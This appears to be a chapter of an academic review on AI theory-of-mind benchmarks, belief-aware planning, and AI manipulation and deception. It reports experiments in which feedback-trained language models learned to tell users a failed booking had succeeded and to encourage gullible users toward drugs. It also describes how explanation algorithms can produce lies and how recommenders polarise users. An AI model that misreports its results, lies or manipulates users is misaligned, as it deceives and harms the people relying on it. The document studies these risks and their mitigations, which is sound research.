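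Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks important information. Language models generated 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators judged valid. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", which might act as cues.

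A later version of the paper added newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

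All five could answer that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they often predicted or judged her behaviour as if she did. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step, because its reasoning left out what the neighbour could know.

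Some of the low scores in the last column may come from the word "reasonable", since paying for mouldy chips is a bad outcome whatever Mary knew. The question about what she will do is not ambiguous in this way. The models had the relevant information but did not use it unprompted. When Gu and colleagues reminded a model of its own answer about awareness by including it in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%.

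Predicting what Mary will do only requires a model to answer a question. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could act to give someone a particular belief. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell them anything. One solution is to let Liam see the machine in the kitchen, send him out, and then move it to the lobby.

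Slater and colleagues also wrote a version of each task in which the model only had to answer questions about a story with the same outcome. The table shows what percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks each model passed. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question correctly.

| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
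| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

Forty people did the acting tasks on a click-and-drag screen, after passing two easy ones to qualify. Their success rate was between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and only GPT-5 did significantly better. But people's results varied less than GPT-5's when Slater and colleagues moved the same tasks to a different setting, for example from a hotel to a military base. This suggests GPT-5's success depended more on the wording or setting. Both people and models were better at bringing about true beliefs than false ones.

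GPT-5's results also show that a model's answers to test questions are a poor guide to what it will do. It acted successfully in 74 tasks where it had failed the questions, and unsuccessfully in 62 where it had answered them all correctly.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word without communicating. In one round, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

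- If each knows the other's job, both should choose "stitches", which relates to both jobs.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, both should choose "bicycle", the one word unconnected with either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. It did poorly in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models matched on the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games when one player was ignorant. Two players choosing at random would match on that word in about 6% of games (1 in 16). In many of the failed games, models kept track of who knew what but still chose the wrong word.

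This was a pilot study with ten scenarios and no human players for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, so it may have had an advantage in guessing which word was supposed to stand out. Most of the other models were small. *CogToM* (2026), a broader test, gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1, more than 8,000 questions of 46 types. It also found uneven performance and persistent weaknesses in particular areas.

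The gap that Gu and colleagues reported therefore persists in some models and tasks, but no longer in all of them. GPT-5 is the most informative case, because it shows a large gap on the supermarket stories and none on the tasks that involve moving people between rooms. This is probably because the room tasks state which beliefs the model must bring about, whereas the story about Mary never mentions beliefs. GPT-5 may reason well about beliefs when told that they matter, but be less good at taking them into account unprompted. The effect of reminders on earlier models fits this explanation. An assistant in someone's home would usually have to consider people's beliefs without being reminded.

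### Predicting what users expect

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can work out what a user has left unsaid. The researchers used follow-up messages in 12,000 real chatbot conversations to identify what users had wanted from the first reply. For example, if someone replies to a recipe that she has no oven, she evidently expected a recipe that suited her kitchen. Each conversation revealed an average of 2.91 such expectations.

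Six models then saw only the user's opening message and had to predict her expectations. With ten guesses, the best model covered only about 40% of the expectations, or slightly more than one per conversation. Models were better at predicting how users wanted a reply organised than what would be practical for users or which constraints users cared about.

An expectation in this study is something the user wanted from a reply, so the result is better evidence about unstated wishes than about beliefs. The sample is also hard because the expectations came from follow-up messages about what the first reply had lacked, which leaves out expectations that the chatbot met without comment. GPT-4o was the strongest model overall, and the other five had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so current models may do better.

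The result still matters for methods that ask users about unstated goals. Those methods compute their questions from a formal model of what the user expects to happen. Without that formal model, a designer might have a language model suggest the questions. If the language model anticipated only 40% of what mattered to the user, the assistant would never ask about the rest.

### What a wrong belief does to a plan

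The wet floor in Klassen and colleagues' simulated kitchen shows how an error in the belief model affects a plan. The robot loses 2 points if it goes around the warning sign. If it knocks the sign down and the woman doesn't know that the floor is wet, she loses 10 points, and the robot weights her losses by 4.01.

Let *q* be the probability, according to the robot's model, that without the sign she won't know the floor is wet. Knocking the sign down then has an expected cost of 4.01 × 10 × *q* = 40.1*q*. The robot goes around the sign if this is more than 2, which happens when *q* is above about 5%.

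She can't see the water, so the correct value of *q* is 100%. The robot that assumed she could see everything had in effect set *q* to 0, which is why it knocked the sign down. A robot that sets *q* at 10% is also badly wrong about her, but it goes around the sign as a well-informed robot would. An error in the belief model changes the plan only if it is large enough to make a different plan look best.

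In the same experiments, one error in the robot's model did no harm. The robot didn't know that one woman would look for the dishes in only one cupboard, but it put them back where she expected them because that was the best plan under its mistaken model too.

Each source of belief models could lead the robot to set *q* too low:

- The woman saw the sign that morning. A logical model with no forgetting still counts her as knowing about the floor in the afternoon, when it has slipped her mind.
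- She steps around the wet patch on her way to the fridge. A Bayesian model takes this as evidence that she knows about the water, but she was avoiding the cat.
- A language model says correctly that she can't see the water, then predicts that she will walk carefully, much as GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would avoid the snake.

A planner with epistemic preferences would go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the designer gives it a preference for the woman to know that the floor is wet, and its initial state wrongly records that she does. The preference is then satisfied before the robot moves, and it stays satisfied when the sign falls, because the description of that action doesn't include any change to her beliefs. The planner can still find the plan that would be optimal if she knew the floor was wet.

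Such errors do less harm when the robot can easily inform people. If it could tell the woman about the floor for a penalty of 1 point, it should do so whenever *q* was above about 2.5%, that is, unless it was at least 97.5% sure that she knew. But a robot that followed this rule for every hazard in the house would spend much of its time telling people what they already knew, and they might stop listening and miss a warning they needed.

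## How a machine that models beliefs can manipulate them

A robot with an accurate model of people's beliefs can tell who needs a warning about a wet floor. It can also predict which false statement a particular person would believe and what she would do as a result. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the mental models they use to make robots understandable would also let AI agents lie to people. How serious this danger is depends on what counts as manipulation and whether a machine would have a reason to manipulate people.

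### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

To *inform* someone is to give her true information from which she can draw her own conclusions. *Persuasion* is broader, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. *Rational persuasion* openly offers facts and sound reasons, and works only if they survive the person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

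Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a formal definition of deception that Ward and other co-authors had developed with causal models of games. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false. S intends an outcome if that outcome is S's reason for acting as it does, which roughly means that S would have been willing to do something else if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway.

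Their example is a war game. One side is strong with 90% probability and weak otherwise, and only that side knows which. It defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this before deciding whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only if the first side is weak. The first side gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If the first side always defends, the enemy does best by attacking only after a retreat. A weak side then gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it bluffs by defending.

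The bluff meets all three conditions, so the weak side deceives the enemy without saying anything. The enemy acts as though it had seen a strong opponent, and the weak side knows it is not strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak side would retreat and collect 3 points, so it must be defending in order to prevent the attack.

This definition can be applied without looking inside the machine, but it covers only beliefs that affect a decision. Suppose Ruth's assistant forges a letter saying that she is healthy, and nothing she will ever do depends on whether she is. By this definition, she has no belief about her health, so the assistant has not deceived her, even if she very much wanted to know the truth.

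### Four features of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, do not settle on one definition of manipulation. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- *Incentive:* influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- *Intent:* the influence is the result of something that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how it serves the system's objective.
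- *Covertness:* the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm:* the person would have been better off without the influence.

None of these is easy to apply. A system may never act on an incentive it has, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive. A definition without intent would include a harmful act that a system took once while trying random actions. Some researchers leave out harm and count all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn.

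The following cases show where the definitions disagree.

- An assistant earns reward when its user travels by train. It tells her about several recent plane crashes, all of them real, and she concludes that flying is more dangerous than taking the train.
- A robot moves the plates while their owner is out, and she is left with a false belief about where they are.
- A robot earns reward when its owner eats fruit. It moves the fruit to the front of the fridge without telling her. She would approve if she knew.
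- A fitness app tells a user who wants to cancel that she would be letting her training partners down.

| Case | Deception, by the causal definition | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Plates | No | No | No | Yes | Slightly |
| Fruit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Guilt trip | No | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |

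Carroll and colleagues use an example similar to the plane crashes to show that manipulation can consist of true statements. Someone who fact-checked each sentence of the assistant's report would find no errors.

The robot that moved the plates caused an epistemic side effect, but it did not deceive anyone, because its reward did not depend on what the owner believed. A court might still want to hold somebody responsible. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, or its foreseeable effects. The last might cover the plates, since a designer could easily have foreseen that people would look for them in the old place.

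People disagree about whether a robot should arrange its owner's fridge to nudge them toward fruit. Some see such nudges as beneficial manipulation, while others think they do harm by bypassing a person's deliberation, even when the result is good. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging, which changes how options are presented, from manipulation. If the owner had asked the robot to arrange the fridge this way, there would be little disagreement. Carroll and colleagues consider influence to be persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it.

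*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses guilt trips as an example of why covertness is an imperfect test of manipulation, since the user knows what the app is trying to do. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about but does not agree to is coercion. But they also define coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and this user can still cancel. Akbulut and colleagues' definition fits this case better, because pressure can weaken someone's judgement without being hidden.

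### The objection from incentives

A designer who follows Klassen and colleagues' proposal builds a machine that scores its plans partly by what people believe. One can object to the whole research programme on these grounds:

1. A planner that scores plans by people's beliefs has a reason to act on those beliefs.
2. It is often cheaper to change a person's mind than to change the world.
3. A better model of what people believe makes it easier to change their minds.

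If all three are true, progress in human-aware planning would produce machines with both a motive and the means to manipulate people.

Suppose a robot's owner wants clean windows, and the robot scores its plans by whether she believes the windows are clean. Washing them takes an hour and saying they are clean takes a second, so the robot will lie if she is likely to believe it. If the designer instead gives the robot a truth preference, which requires her belief to match the facts as the robot understands them, the lie would not satisfy it. A robot can therefore have a reason to influence someone's beliefs without having a reason to falsify them, and the objection applies only when a false belief scores at least as well as a true one. Some of the preferences in the section on planning allow this, including the preference that Bob not know where the cup is.

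The reply to the objection is that systems trained on human approval already have this incentive, although nobody has written it down. If the owner rates the robot's work, its reward depends on whether she thinks the windows are clean, even if the designer never mentions beliefs. Carroll and colleagues expect that, unless constrained, systems trained with RLHF will have an incentive to win evaluators' approval by any means, including manipulation. According to the reply, a designer who states the incentive openly can at least see it and limit it.

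Intent is also easier to measure in a planner with epistemic preferences, because its objective and its model of the world are written out in full. Carroll and colleagues point out that most tests for intent need access to both, and that both are hard to extract from a language model.

### One false statement instead of two true ones

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati showed that the group's methods for explaining plans could produce lies with only slight changes. In model reconciliation, every update to the person's mental model has to agree with the machine's own model. They dropped this requirement.

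In their example, a robot is inside a damaged building and Dave supervises it from outside. He asks for a photo of the swimming pool, and the robot plans to go through the pump room. Dave is puzzled, because his map shows a direct way in from the engine room. The robot can justify its route truthfully by telling him about rubble in two places, but a single false statement would also work:

- The robot says there is no door between the engine room and the pool. This is a *lie of omission*, because the robot denies something that is in its own model.
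- The robot says that rubble is blocking that door. This is a *lie of commission*, because the robot makes up something that is not in its model.

Either lie is shorter than a truthful explanation and passes the same test, because it makes the robot's plan optimal in Dave's mental model. In everyday speech, a lie of omission usually means keeping quiet about something, but this robot says something false. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that the same lie can fall into either category, depending on how the designer writes the model.

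Such lies can take a program a long time to find. A truthful program only has to search the differences between the two models. If each model has 20 items and the models differ in four, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of true updates. A program that may claim anything about the items in either model has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations to search, or about a trillion. Lies of omission are the easiest to compute, because the program only deletes items.

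The robot can also mislead Dave without telling him anything. Suppose it climbs over the rubble along the route he expects. The plan is explicable to him, so he has no reason to ask questions and never finds out that the robot's real goal was to relax by the pool.

An earlier paper, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), stresses that such behaviour does not require a mistake in the machine's goal. The robot and Dave may both want to search the building as fast as possible. If radio bandwidth is limited and a lie saves time, a robot with exactly the right team goal may choose to lie. Learning people's goals more accurately would therefore not prevent the lie. If the goal was incomplete because Dave also wanted to hear the truth, then a correct description of the task is not enough, and somebody has to specify Dave's epistemic preferences too.

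Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that a designer has to program these lies deliberately. The one exception they identify is the minimal explanation, which routinely omits true facts and leaves misconceptions uncorrected. They also doubt that helpful lies would be worthwhile over a long relationship, since people who discover them will trust the machine less.

### What people think of helpful lies

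The 2019 paper includes a survey of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who imagined searching a building after an earthquake. Participants judged three ways of misleading a teammate to help the team:

- telling the teammate that an unexplored area is clear, so that the teammate goes the other way;
- giving one false reason for a route instead of several true ones;
- blocking the teammate's path so that the teammate has to open a locked door, which the participant can then use.

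In one version, 49 people judged whether they should do this to a human teammate. In another, 50 judged a robot doing it to a human. In the third, 48 judged whether they should do it to a robot.

Opinions split into two camps in all three versions, with few people in the middle. Chakraborti and Kambhampati found that people were more tolerant of deceiving a robot than a human. About 60% approved of giving a robot a false reason for a route. Support for the lie largely disappeared when participants learned that a human teammate would find out about it, but not when the teammate was a robot. Whether a person or a robot told the lie made little difference overall.

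Only about 50 people judged each version, and approval across all the questions was around 10% higher when the teammate was a robot, so some of the difference may be chance. Participants were also told that the lie would work. More importantly, they always took the position of the deceiver or an onlooker, so nobody was asked whether they would accept being misled by a robot themselves, which is what a designer would need to know.

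### Systems that learned to influence people

A system that learns from people's reactions can learn to deceive them without being programmed to. Researchers have shown this with recommender systems, which choose what users see on news and social media sites. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls it *user tampering* when a recommender changes its users' opinions to increase their later engagement.

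A causal diagram can show how a recommender could manipulate its users' beliefs. The recommender has a record of clicks and earns reward for further clicks. Clicks also depend on the user's interests, which are not in the record. For example, two students may click on the same three articles about student politics, she because she follows politics and he because his friends are in the photos. An article about national politics will probably appeal only to her. What people read can also change their interests and opinions, so the diagram contains a path from the recommendation, through the user's opinions, to later clicks and reward. Carroll and colleagues use such paths to identify incentives.

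Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran a simulation with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its first recommendations, because polarised users clicked more reliably on content that matched their new views. The simulation was small, and the users' opinions shifted according to rules the researchers chose. It shows that an algorithm will exploit this weakness if users have it, but not how strongly real users would respond.

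Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each conversation, the user talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or asked about politics.

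In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from booking, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The set-up resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides error messages, and their theory would predict the outcome.

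In the conversations about personal problems, some users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them to do things like take drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The character descriptions of these users implied they were gullible, but Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on that. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

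The users were simulated and other language models generated their ratings, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered it too costly, and possibly unethical, to repeat the training with real users. They cite a study by Wen and co-authors from the same year, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

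The evidence therefore supports the first half of the reply to the objection. Training on approval can give a system an incentive to manipulate people and teach it to act on that incentive, even when its design includes no epistemic preference.

There is less evidence for the second half, that stating the incentive makes it possible to constrain it. Williams and colleagues tried to constrain their models without changing the incentive. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the assistant from claiming false successes, but the reward for good ratings remained, and the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter did not catch.

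A formal definition of deception can rule out more than one tactic at a time. Sahbane and colleagues checked policies against the causal definition during training and rejected the deceptive ones. In both of their games, the agent then learned the best honest policy. But both games had only one step and were small enough for the program to check every possible situation. The results show that a designer can constrain a stated incentive in principle, but they don't show that this would work for an assistant talking to real people.

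### How persuasive AI systems are

The claim that minds are easy to change needs evidence from real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

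The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how much further AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

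The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours practising with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this practice, they moved ratings by 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

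The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the average number of claims predicted how far opinions moved (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75).

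Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Akbulut and colleagues define presenting accurate facts as rational persuasion and misrepresenting facts to get around someone's reasoning as manipulation, so these participants could hardly have told which they were getting.

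The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

These effects were large but mostly temporary. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

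It is therefore easy to change someone's mind for an hour, at least on a policy question in a text chat with a stranger, but apparently much harder to change it for a year. That difficulty is only partly reassuring, because users usually rate an assistant straight after the conversation, and Klassen and colleagues' planner counts what people believe at the end of the plan. In both cases, a belief that faded the next day would count as much as a permanent one.

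### Ability and tendency

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI systems to persuade people, so the results show what the systems can do when asked, not how often an assistant would try to change someone's mind on its own initiative. A system that often tries to manipulate people might also be bad at it.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two harms of manipulation. *Process harm* is interference with a person's reasoning, which occurs even if the manipulation fails. *Outcome harm* occurs if she is led to believe or do something against her interests. They estimated process harm by counting how often a model used manipulative tactics (its *propensity*), and outcome harm by measuring how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed (its *efficacy*).

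Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, involved 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each participant either read a set of information cards or had a conversation of at least five turns with the model. The cards, like the conversations, presented only one side, so one-sidedness alone could not explain any difference between the groups. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative tactics. In others, it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive the participant or make up information. Afterwards, participants could act on their new opinions, including with money.

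The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed what participants believed and did. Results differed between topics and between countries. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a developer who only counts them before releasing a model could misjudge its effect on users. Measuring only changes in belief would not be enough either, because it would not distinguish manipulation from a good argument.

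Even the milder version of the test gave the model a hidden goal, so it does not show what the model does when a user simply asks for help. Williams and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of how a model could become manipulative without being instructed to, but it used simulated users and much smaller models. Neither study shows how often current assistants manipulate people in ordinary use.

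### What a belief model adds

The claim that better belief models make manipulation easier has mixed support. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender can shift opinions using only a record of clicks. The AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were more persuasive because they made more claims, not because they read people better. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Findings on messages tailored to individuals also conflict. Akbulut and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Matz and co-authors found messages matched to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, while a 2025 study by Hackenburg and co-authors found only small effects.

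Knowing about the person matters more when the aim is to exploit a particular weakness or plant a particular false belief. The model that encouraged 2% of its users to do harmful things first had to identify them. The robot's lie about the door works only because the robot knows that Dave's map shows one there. In Slater and colleagues' tests, a model had to track what Liam had seen to make him believe that the coffee machine was in the kitchen.

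Human-aware planners deal with specific beliefs of this kind, so the objection applies to them more strongly than the research on political persuasion would suggest. However, a planner that can make only true statements would have far fewer ways to act on the incentive than a language model that can write anything.

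## Which changes of belief an AI system may bring about

Limiting a machine to true statements is the simplest of several rules that could govern how it affects people's beliefs. A designer could also penalise it for causing false beliefs, require it to leave beliefs as they are, take away its reason to influence them, or allow only the influence that people would approve of. These rules give different answers in four cases:

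- Paul is planning a surprise party for Ruth on Saturday. Her software assistant knows about it from the baker's e-mails, and Ruth asks whether she has any plans that day.
- A child asks a household robot whether the tooth fairy took her tooth. Her parents took it, and they would like the robot to say yes.
- A news app hides bad news to spare its reader.
- A patient will probably die within a year. Her doctor thinks she is better off not knowing, and the hospital's AI system answers her questions between visits.

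Klassen and colleagues mention two complications. Revealing a surprise party gives someone a true belief that people may consider harmful, while parents who talk about the tooth fairy cause a false belief that society accepts. They leave the question of when a system should avoid such effects to future research.

### Saying only what the machine believes

This rule forbids lies. A designer can implement it by giving every announcement the precondition that the machine believes what it announces. The robot is then not allowed to tell the child that the tooth fairy came, though it can change the subject.

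In the other three cases, the machine can mislead people without breaking the rule. The assistant can tell Ruth that her calendar for Saturday is empty, which is true because Paul has kept the party out of it. The news app can publish only accurate stories and still leave its reader unaware of a war. The hospital's system can describe the patient's next treatment correctly and never mention how long she has to live.

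An explanation can also be true without being the real reason. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's survey about searching a damaged building included a case where someone justifies a route by saying that two parts of the building are not connected. This is true, but the person did not use it to plan the route. Only 15% of participants objected to giving a human teammate this explanation, and more than half approved. The explanation would satisfy a rule against lies, but not a stricter rule that the stated reason be the real one.

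Requiring the machine to tell the whole truth would close these gaps, but it would ruin the party and give Ruth's test result to anyone who asked. Neither version covers actions, so neither applies to the robot that moved the plates without saying anything.

### Penalising the false beliefs that the machine causes

A broader rule forbids the machine to leave people with false beliefs that they would not otherwise have had, whether it causes them by speaking or by acting. The reward that Klassen and colleagues designed cannot do this directly, because it has no record of what people believe. With such a record, a designer could subtract

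λ Σᵢ max(0, fᵢ(π) − fᵢ(π₀))

from the score of a plan π. Here fᵢ(π) is 1 if the person ends up with a false belief about fact *i* and 0 if she doesn't, π₀ is the baseline that the machine is compared with, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

As with physical side effects, the obvious baseline is what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, but "doing nothing" can mean several things. For the news app, it could mean:

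- showing a blank screen, in which case hiding the war causes no false belief, because the reader would not have heard about it from the app anyway;
- showing every story in order of publication, in which case hiding the war does cause one;
- not existing, in which case the answer depends on whether she would have bought a newspaper.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also measure influence against a policy of inaction. They acknowledge that such a policy can be hard to define in practice, and recommend more caution about influence where defining it is hardest.

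The rule also lets a machine lie to people who are already mistaken. The child believed in the tooth fairy before she asked, so a robot that says yes gives her no new false belief. If the patient already wrongly expects to recover, the hospital's system could tell her every day that she will. The designer could reduce this problem by also penalising the machine for making people more confident in something false.

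Ruth's assistant may keep quiet about the party, since she would have thought she was free on Saturday anyway. But if it put her off by saying that Paul was away that weekend, it would add a new false belief and incur the penalty.

### Keeping beliefs as they are

Another option is to penalise any change in what a person believes. Klassen and colleagues mention a reward that encourages an agent to keep a human's belief stable, which Wang and co-authors proposed in 2020, though not as a safety measure. The idea has some appeal for political opinions, since a designer may not want a household robot to change anyone's vote.

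For facts, a penalty for changing people's beliefs can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose the owner of some plates is 95% sure that they are in the cupboard by the window, but the robot moved them while she was out. If the robot says nothing, her belief doesn't change and the robot receives no penalty. If it leaves a note, her confidence that the plates are in that cupboard falls to 5%. With a penalty of 10 points for a change from 0 to 100%, the robot loses 9 points for leaving the note, so it scores higher by leaving her with a false belief. Klassen and colleagues point out that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing.

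The rule permits the machine to mislead people in all four cases, because nobody's beliefs change. Ruth still thinks she is free on Saturday, and the patient still expects to live.

A designer could instead require the machine to preserve people's *knowledge*. The robot would then have to put the plates back or tell the owner where they are, because otherwise her true belief would become false. This is close to penalising false beliefs, with the starting situation as the baseline. The requirement still gives the hospital's system no reason to tell the patient something she never knew.

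### Removing the incentive to influence beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to train a system that gains nothing by changing people's beliefs or preferences, without saying which ones people should have. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them, and a system that benefits from changing them could do damage.

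Their method uses *causal influence diagrams*, which have nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, joined by arrows that show what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to tell from the diagram which nodes a system may have an incentive to observe and which it may have an incentive to control. When the system makes a single decision, it can have an incentive to control a node only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that node to the reward. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may therefore have an incentive to change a reader's opinions, because its recommendations affect her opinions and her opinions affect what she later clicks.

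A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effect that travels along that path. Let *a* be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z the reader's opinions. An ordinary system maximises U(a, Z_a), the total reward when her opinions are whatever *a* makes them. Farquhar and colleagues' system maximises

U(a, Z_ā),

the total reward when it takes action *a* but her opinions develop as they would have done after the default action.

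Suppose a reader shown a balanced selection of articles clicks 10 times this week and 10 times next week. Shown an inflammatory selection, she clicks 8 times this week, but her opinions harden and she clicks 14 times next week. If her opinions had developed as they would by default, she would have clicked only 8 times in that second week.

| Selection | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
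| Balanced | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Inflammatory | 8 + 14 = 22 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

The ordinary system chooses the inflammatory articles, and the path-specific system chooses the balanced ones.

The designer has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate part would develop under some trusted policy. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is now.

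### What it costs to remove the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the lost reward with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the agent's reward as if he were still on the short path. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path for 1 point. If he falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it doesn't ignore changes that have already happened.

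The loss of 9 points is intended, since nobody wanted the agent to earn them that way. In a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate made them change more slowly without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. It added less than 15% to the training time.

The preferences still changed, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. A system without an incentive to influence people can still influence them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need to assume that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may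 be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. They say that proving stability is an open problem.

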